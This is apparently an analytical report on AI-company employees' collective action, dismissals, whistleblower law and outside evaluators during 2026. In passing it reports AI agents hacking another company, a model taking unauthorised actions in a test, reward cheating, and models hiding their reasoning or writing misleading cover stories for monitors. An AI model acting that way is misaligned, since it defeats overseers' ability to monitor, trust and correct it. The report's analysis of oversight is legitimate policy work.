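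A study could compare how often the richer and poorer groups resigned in protest, signed public letters or took concerns to a regulator, over several years and several companies. If the richer group did so more often, that would support the view that wealth frees people, while the opposite result would support the view that shares buy silence. Outsiders could attempt a rough version without a company's help, because resignations and signatures are often public, as are many hiring dates. They would miss internal objections, which are more common and may matter more. The result might also be too imprecise to settle much, because few people join in the weeks around any one funding round.

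## Whether employees acting together have changed company decisions

In 2023 OpenAI's staff won a demand that also protected their own jobs and shares. Staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have acted together on other matters, mainly how armed forces may use their work and how fast AI should advance, but they have usually not got what they asked for.

### Google in 2018 and 2024

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google gave way and let the contract lapse in 2019. Fortune (2026) credits the protest with making the company wary of any defence work.

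Google's staff had kept their own work out of Maven, but the Pentagon's programme continued because the software company Palantir took over Google's part. Lovely adds that a few years later Maven became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's models in classified settings.

In 2024, Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 of the protesters and kept the contract.

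The dismissals may have frightened some people into silence, but they also drew attention to the cause. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who later resigned, said she first learned about Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. London had no organised opposition then, but by February 2026 she was helping to lead a demonstration outside DeepMind's office.

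### Two letters about the Pentagon

That same month, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The government wanted permission for any lawful use. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the law already lets the department buy private data about citizens and analyse it in bulk. A company that allows any lawful use may therefore allow a great deal of surveillance.

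Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and keep refusing what Anthropic had refused. The Decoder counted about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. By May, Lovely put the totals at nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini. None of these employees threatened to stop work.

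The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract, and the government named the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously kept for firms tied to hostile states. OpenAI then agreed to a contract that permits autonomous killing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. In March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's legal challenge. Fortune (2026) called the brief an unusual show of solidarity between rivals' staff. Anthropic kept its limits, but its executives had decided to do so before the letter appeared.

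Google was still negotiating a deal to allow its AI in classified military work when, on Monday 27 April 2026, hundreds of its AI researchers asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified work. The number of signatories soon passed 600. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared just after noon, Washington time, and Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Managers can hardly have considered the letter in the time between, though they had known since February that many of their staff objected.

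Staff may have influenced the contract's wording. The deal lets the government use Google's models for any lawful purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", according to *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026). Those limits are close to the ones staff had asked Dean for. But Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes another clause, which gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The contract therefore names the limits but leaves the government to decide whether it is respecting them. Google may also have copied the wording from other companies' deals, with no influence from its staff.

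### The union at DeepMind

On 5 May staff at Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. *The Guardian* reported that they had voted to unionise, while DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been no such vote. Both can be right, since the voters seem to have been only the staff who were already organising.

The organisers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI. They also asked for a commitment not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. They said that if Google refused, they would consider protests and "research strikes", in which researchers would quietly hold back their best work on products such as Gemini.

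A research strike makes a poor threat because managers who can't tell that it is happening have no reason to make concessions to end it. Announcing the idea in a newspaper may have helped the organisers, because managers could now suspect a strike whenever progress was slow. There are no reports of anyone carrying one out. The closest case was Liguori's own protest in April, when she used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced the Pentagon deal. She later said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

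On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed. A union official complained that managers had left the talks to the personnel department, which treated them as a box-ticking exercise, while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which draws on a report in WIRED. No ballot had taken place by the start of December.

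The unions may lose at DeepMind. Staff at the British studios of Rockstar Games, another employer of skilled programmers, voted 75.3% to 24.7% against union recognition in November, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). That vote was mainly about pay and conditions and took place in the weeks when the company released Grand Theft Auto VI, so it is weak evidence about DeepMind.

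Winning might not get the organisers what they most want either. If Google is right that a union could bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, the union would have to raise military contracts informally, backed by an implicit threat of lawful action over pay. A secret ballot would still show how many of the 1,000 or so eligible staff want a union, including those unwilling to sign an open letter in public.

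### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

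The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Anthropic said its own research, published the month before, had pointed to the same need. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

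The open letter was hardly a case of staff putting pressure on their employers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures from each company with the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. The signatures came to 9.8% of that number at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Support was highest where the chief executive had signed, which may be because staff followed his lead or because Anthropic recruits people who already worry about AI.

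The wording also helped to attract signatures. Thezvi thinks it went about as far as it could without losing many of the people and companies that backed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the statement played down the danger, and said phrases such as "may need" are what it usually takes to get signatories. Organisers of a letter have to choose between a strong demand and a long list of names, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how much the signatories would risk for it.

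### What caused the pauses

Within five weeks of the statement, both companies announced that they had paused some training. OpenAI stopped part of its work for two weeks in August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of that month that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Some people in the industry gave the statement credit, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). One was an OpenAI employee who uses the pseudonym Roon and had signed the statement, but he added that next time the industry should act before "any absurd loss of control events".

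The incidents he meant are a better explanation. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Both companies blamed the environments in which they train models by trial and error. By the time work resumed, they had added systems that detect or block such behaviour, as one would expect of companies repairing a particular fault. OpenAI also had a new model, Astra, and could not rule out that its hacking abilities were critical.

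Anthropic's conduct also counts against the statement as a cause, because endorsing the idea of pacing evidently did not commit the company to stopping anything. In mid-August, more than two weeks after endorsing the statement, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

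It is harder to say how far the incidents produced the statement, but they probably brought in signatures for a text people were already preparing. Nolan writes that the incidents prompted the statement, but OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only about a week before publication, which is little time to agree on a text and collect more than 1,100 names at rival companies. The text is also about automated research and doesn't mention hacking.

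The statement may have had an effect later. When Anthropic announced its pause, it mentioned that many of its staff had signed it, and promised to say more about how it would help with coordination. In September, lawmakers responsible for three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is the best candidate for a decision the statement influenced, because Amodei said that no particular incident had led to it. But he had signed the statement himself, and might have made the same decision if none of his staff had.

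Staff may also have influenced OpenAI's pause without any letter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without the pause. He is an outsider, and OpenAI gave other reasons, but several senior safety staff had recently left. If he is right, fear of resignations had more effect than the 1,134 signatures, although the people leaving had made no joint demand.

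### Two smaller protests in the autumn

In October some staff at DeepMind found that their contracts contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had just resigned, had complained about the clause through a formal internal disclosure in September, and nothing changed. He published the clause on 21 October, the day the BBC broadcast Liguori's criticisms. Dozens of staff discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. By early November Google had stopped binding new recruits to the clause after they leave.

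In November Google announced that schools which turned off its AI tools would lose access to its search engine from the following year. The Alphabet Workers Union organised a petition against the policy, which more than 500 employees signed. Managers acknowledged the petition but answered none of its demands, according to Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026). Three of the largest school districts in the US began to discuss other search engines. If Google reverses the policy, the prospect of losing those customers will be a likelier reason than the petition.

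### What the successes had in common

| Action | Demand | Who joined | Threat | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Leave a Pentagon programme | Thousands | None made jointly, but several resigned | Google let the contract lapse, and Palantir took the work |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | End an Israeli government contract | At least the 50 or so dismissed | Sit-ins | Google dismissed them and kept the contract |
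| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse surveillance and autonomous killing | About 1,100 at Google and OpenAI | None | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| Letter on classified work, April 2026 | Refuse classified work | Over 600 at Google | None | Google signed the same day |
| DeepMind union, from May 2026 | End military use, create an ethics body, allow refusals | Unknown share of about 1,000 staff | Protests and "research strikes" | Google refused recognition, and a ballot is pending |
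| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help to develop tools for pacing | 1,134 at launch | None | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| Lifelong ban on criticism, October 2026 | Remove the clause | Dozens at DeepMind | None | Google partly gave way |
| AI in schools, November 2026 | Keep search available without AI | Over 500 at Google | None | No answer to the demands |

The number of people involved explains little about which efforts succeeded. Google gave way to dozens of people over a contract clause but ignored more than 600 over classified work. Thousands won on Project Maven, but about 1,100 lost on a narrower military demand eight years later.

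The size of the concession fits the results better. Google gave up almost nothing by dropping an embarrassing clause that it might never have enforced, and endorsing a request to the government did not commit OpenAI and Anthropic to any immediate action. The demands that failed would have required the companies to give up a contract or some control over their business.

Project Maven is the exception, since Google gave up a contract it could have kept. By 2026 a company had more to lose by making the same kind of concession. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing them. In February 2025 Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and it had also shown that it would dismiss employees who protested. Its staff may also have become less determined, so the comparison can't show which change mattered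 most.

The table contains hardly any test of a credible threat to stop work. Only the DeepMind organisers have mentioned one, and they proposed a strike that managers might not notice. A threat matters because of a simple calculation that any employer can make. A company has reason to give way when

cost of the concession < chance that staff will act × damage if they do

Suppose a concession would cost $100 million and a walkout would cost $1 billion. Managers should concede if they think a walkout is more than 10% likely. If 600 people sign a letter that doesn't mention stopping work, managers will probably put the chance far below 10%, so only very cheap concessions will seem worth making. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, with jobs waiting for them at Microsoft, and they won within days. Nobody has made a threat like that for a demand that would benefit the public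 at the company's expense, so it's unknown whether one would work.

Publicity can partly substitute for a strike. Google ignored Kirsch's internal complaint about the clause for weeks, then made some concessions nine days after he made the complaint public. Publicity works best against practices that managers would be ashamed to defend. Google was willing to defend its Pentagon contract publicly, and its spokeswoman said the company was proud of the work.

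### Substitution between firms

Even when a company gives way to its staff, another company may do the work they objected to. Palantir replaced Google on Project Maven, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. By May 2026 the Pentagon had classified agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. If a walkout had forced one of them to withdraw, the Pentagon would still have had agreements with the other six.

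This weakens employees' leverage. The public gains less from a company's refusal, because the work goes ahead elsewhere. The company also loses more by agreeing to its employees' demands, because a rival gets the money and perhaps a lasting relationship with the customer. Managers can then truthfully tell staff that a concession would hurt the company and help nobody.

Substitutes are not always as good. Lovely reports that the government depended on Anthropic more than ever after their dispute, because the company's unreleased Mythos model was so capable at hacking. He adds that both sides were said to be seeking peace. A refusal therefore matters most at a company that is well ahead of its rivals, and only until they catch up.

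The same problem affects any attempt to slow AI research. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" said they turned to government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, uses the argument about countries to defend military AI. He told Dennis that it would be "beyond naive" to assume that America's adversaries were not pushing ahead.

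Suppose three companies could each supply a dangerous service, and the staff at each have a 50% chance of making their employer refuse. If the three groups act separately, the chance that all three companies refuse is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the groups succeed or fail together, the chance could be as high as 50%. But if the staff at one company don't want it to refuse, the chance is zero, however well the others organise.

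That last case is realistic. Thezvi noticed that no SpaceX staff had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Concern about AI is strongest among the staff of Anthropic, whose managers need the least persuading, and seems weakest at the companies where a refusal would do the most to close the gap.

### Acting at several companies at once

In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). They thought this tactic could work only if nobody knew where the others stood, so they published a list of names.

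A small calculation shows what they were trying to change. Suppose that staff at two companies both think a training run is reckless, and that preventing it everywhere is worth 10 to each group, in whatever units they care about. If only one group refuses, the run goes ahead at the other company, and those who refused lose 6 in pay, standing and their company's position. Let *p* be the chance that the other group also refuses. Refusing is worthwhile if

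10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 37.5%. Below that, each group will carry on with work that both would like to stop.

Shares make a joint refusal harder to agree on. If a group would gain 4 by carrying on while its rival stopped, perhaps because its company's shares would rise, *p* has to be above 50%. If it would gain 10 or more, no promise from the other side is enough. Executives are probably closer to that point than most researchers, so staff may find it easier than their employers to agree on a joint refusal. Staff become less likely to agree as their own holdings grow.

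A list of names raises *p* only if signing is evidence of what people would do. Just over 100 people at OpenAI signed the February letter, about 1% of the staff that Trask counted there in July, and they didn't promise to do anything. A researcher at Google would have learned from it that some people at OpenAI agreed with her, but not that they would stop work. A secret research strike would do even less to raise *p*, because staff at other companies couldn't see it.

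*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, proposes that employee organisations at rival companies make conditional agreements. Its example is a "looped transformer", a design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build one before Anthropic did, organisers at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If the Anthropic organisers said yes, both groups could refuse to build it, and neither company would need to fear being overtaken by the other.

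The post argues that American labour law would help more than people expect. Two employees acting together over working conditions already have legal protection, even without a recognised union, and a company may not dismiss them for belonging to an organisation or planning demands. Many safety demands, such as whistleblower protection or more safety staff, also concern working conditions. Automated AI research does too, because it threatens researchers' jobs. Employees who strike over something else lose their protection against dismissal, but the post suggests this hardly matters for people a company can barely replace.

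Astral Codex Ten also expects unions to have an advantage under competition law. If two companies agree to slow their research, regulators may treat it as collusion, and an OpenAI signatory of "Pacing the Frontier" named antitrust as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Agreements between unions attract less scrutiny. But a footnote in the post says that the looped transformer example may be borderline legal, and that recognised unions, which have the widest exemptions, must keep more strictly to workplace matters.

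Like any partial agreement, the plan would not bind outsiders, and the post concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build what OpenAI and Anthropic had given up. The plan's defenders hope that a deal between those two companies would set a standard for others or give governments a starting point. This is plausible for a design choice whose drawbacks are easy to explain, but less plausible for slowing research in general, because every month of restraint would help whoever had stayed out.

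Some staff are already organising. Astral Codex Ten mentions a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, and DeepMind's organisers hope that British staff of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them. But the DeepMind campaign began in February 2025 and took 21 months to reach the arbitration committee, at a single company, in a country with a legal procedure for this. If companies went from automated coding to automated research in under four months, as in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, staff who began organising at the start would still be waiting for a ballot at the end.

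## What happens to employees who dissent, and what could outlast them

One employee can resign or publish an objection in a day, while organising a union takes years. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in one week of February 2026, a researcher announced he was leaving Anthropic, partly to write poetry, and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns. That week OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that very capable AI benefits everyone. Neither resignation seems to have changed anything at the companies.

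### A resignation at Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to the company's race with OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested. Giving it up made his warning more credible. The amount he lost depends on the size of his grant. Every 10,000 restricted stock units forfeited in September would have been worth $830,000 when Anthropic listed ten weeks later.

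But Coxon had little to bargain with. He was one of about 5,000 employees, he left without making any demands, and his managers were already discussing the same danger in public. Four days after he resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, but Amodei had probably begun writing it before the resignation.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Few companies would let a senior employee say this about their product, so his case is some evidence that Anthropic's researchers can still speak openly. But Hubinger defended the company's good faith, and an employee who accused it of hiding a specific test result might be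 treated less well.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the news site Common Dreams' summary of the report. A spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, but did not identify the organisation or the information.

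Korbak gave his account a week later, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard walked him out. The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

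Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when they communicated with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email but had told an executive about it, and that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it.

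OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. The company also agreed with part of the letter, saying in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that preserving the ability to monitor models requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It promised to announce contracts with outside safety assessors within weeks.

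These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", which may not have matched the written policies. OpenAI may have enforced a rule that everyone had been ignoring, or it may know of something worse that it has chosen not to publish. Korbak inferred his explanation from what he had been working on and offered no document to support it. OpenAI's explanation is no easier to check, because the company never said what the breach was.

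The dismissals may deter other employees whichever side is right. A researcher who can't find out what the three were fired for can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the simplest way to keep her job is to have fewer of them. Wang warned that anybody who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, and urged employees to take a stand. The public response came mostly from politicians. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand an explanation.

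The case also shows that specialised knowledge can give an employee little leverage. Few people knew more about the Hugging Face attack than Korbak, and METR's report on it had come out only weeks earlier. OpenAI could still do without him, because his work did more to protect the public and the company's reputation than to advance the next model.

### The argument over whether to continue training

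In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

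The employees worried that the methods for controlling models were failing. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. Researchers used to catch the cheating by reading the reasoning a model wrote before it answered. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Korbak said he had warned about this same loss of monitoring.

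One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. That would protect customers from dangerous models and the public from people who would misuse them. But almost no one except staff would be able to examine the models, and the company could still use them to automate its staff's work. Anthropic rejected the idea that this would be enough, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

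Employees of several companies also told Mills that their executives didn't understand how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first. Yet the executives' public statements were almost as alarming as what employees said in private. Sam Altman, for example, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Both sides seem to see a danger but disagree about whether a company should stop before its competitors do.

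It is hard to tell how common these views are. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the staff. None of them is reported to have refused to work on a model.

Six days after the article, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, but the article can't have caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing on 26 October. Attentive investors knew about the delay before Amodei's essay, so the jump in Anthropic's share price that day is even weaker evidence of how they value caution.

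### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws usually cover employees who report crimes to the authorities. But much of what these people objected to is legal, and the dispute at OpenAI was about talking to an outside safety organisation. The table compares what conduct the main laws allow employees to report and whom they can tell. It includes UK law because Google DeepMind has an office in London.

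| Law | Who is covered | A danger that breaks no law | Telling an outside safety organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company fails to respond properly | No |
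| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work | Only if it breaches EU rules or defeats their purpose | Only under the conditions for going public |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers in Great Britain | Yes, if it is likely to endanger somebody's health or safety | Only under strict conditions |

SB 53 goes further than most American law by protecting warnings about lawful conduct, but it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so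 the law doesn't protect a researcher who objects to a Pentagon contract.

The limit on who is covered would probably exclude an engineer who works on training data and notices examples that teach a model a hidden loyalty to the chief executive, because her job is not to manage safety risks. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but only if they reasonably believe that something illegal has happened.

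SB 53 protects disclosures only to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. It does not cover disclosures to METR, so whether it protected Korbak could depend on why OpenAI dismissed him. If OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR, the law gives him little protection. If his internal warnings about monitoring contributed, and he had good reason to think the danger was catastrophic, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

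Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. It would cover more people than SB 53 and would also let employees take their concerns to members of Congress. Companies could not make staff sign away its protections, as OpenAI tried to make departing employees sign away their right to criticize it. Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have improved the prospects for AI safety legislation, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But a broad federal law could do harm if it overrode state laws, including SB 53's protections.

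In the EU, the directive protects people who report breaches of listed areas of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious danger can be a breach that people are protected for reporting. It is less clear how far this protection applies to models that a company never puts on the market, the kind that worried Mills' sources.

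The directive also comes closest to protecting employees who talk to an outside safety group. Employees may go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The directive's preamble lists telling civil society organisations as an example of going public. But most frontier researchers work in California or London, where the directive does not apply.

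British law can protect a worker who reports a danger even if the danger isn't illegal, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. So Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism could not legally have stopped a researcher from properly reporting a danger to a regulator, though a researcher who didn't know this might have kept quiet.

None of these laws clearly protects a private conversation with METR, probably because legislators were thinking of whistleblowers who go to an authority with the power to act. But METR may understand a frontier model better than most authorities do. A company can solve this without a change in the law by making METR an authorised recipient and writing down what staff may tell it.

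### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could keep watching a company after its researchers had lost their leverage, because the evaluators' role doesn't depend on the company needing their labour. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that employees face.

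Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the removed material. Other evaluators have less freedom. The nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

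METR cannot see model architecture, the basic design of the models. This matters because a change of design could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, as The Information reported about OpenAI. METR might notice that it could no longer follow a model's reasoning but be unable to find out why.

The companies can also end these arrangements. They choose their evaluators, and the White House accord in which they promised to use outside auditors is voluntary. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised. If Congress required evaluators, as Amodei proposes, a company could no longer dismiss them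 all, but it might still choose lenient ones unless a regulator made the choice.

Staff probably have enough leverage to improve these arrangements now, because the companies have already accepted the principle and granting more access would be a smaller concession than giving up a contract. METR's six evaluators also need employees to tell them where to look, because they can't watch every agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August, or 5,000 per evaluator. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, and an employee who demanded this as a written right would also be protecting herself.

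Job candidates also have some leverage. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Amodei has an obvious reason to tell this story, and thezvi suspects that some candidates cite safety practices because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic. But if Amodei is even partly right, a few dozen sought-after researchers who asked every company about its evaluators could achieve more than a petition. This will stop working when companies no longer compete to hire researchers.

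Automation would also make evaluators such as METR less useful if they relied on interviews, because employees who no longer understand the research can't tell them where to look. To remain useful without the staff's help, evaluators would need direct access to records of the agents' work, and their own trusted AI systems to read those records.

### Compulsory reports and the power to halt a model

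Companies choose whether to disclose how much of their research they have automated, and each uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues want a government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a minimum reporting standard. They would focus the standard on how much review and decision-making companies have handed over to AI, since AI agents already carry out most of the work. Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and that they publicly disclose serious incidents.

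Such rules would also make whistleblowing safer. At present, it is alarming but legal for people to read almost none of the agents' work. If companies had to report how much people read, submitting a false figure would be an offence, and California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported it, whatever her job.

A company could not abandon a legal duty as it can a voluntary promise, but it could comply while telling the government very little. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Anthropic has already written a separate framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. The agency receiving the reports might also stop reading them carefully, or a new administration might weaken the standard.

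Reports alone don't stop anything. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

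This is the only one of the proposals that could stop a company that needed none of its staff and had stopped listening to its evaluators. It would have no effect if the government chose not to use it. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not. A government could also misuse the power. The administration that called Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow certain military uses might have found it useful to threaten to block the company's next model. Amodei's administrative process would make this harder, but it would depend on courts and officials willing to resist pressure from the White House.

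Companies don't pass laws, so staff can't win one by threatening their employers, but they can influence what the companies lobby for. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A demand that a company stop opposing audits it publicly supports would be easy to grant and hard for executives to refuse openly, and outsiders could check whether the company had kept its word. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

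### A wait before new models do research

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could lengthen, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and says it may extend it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

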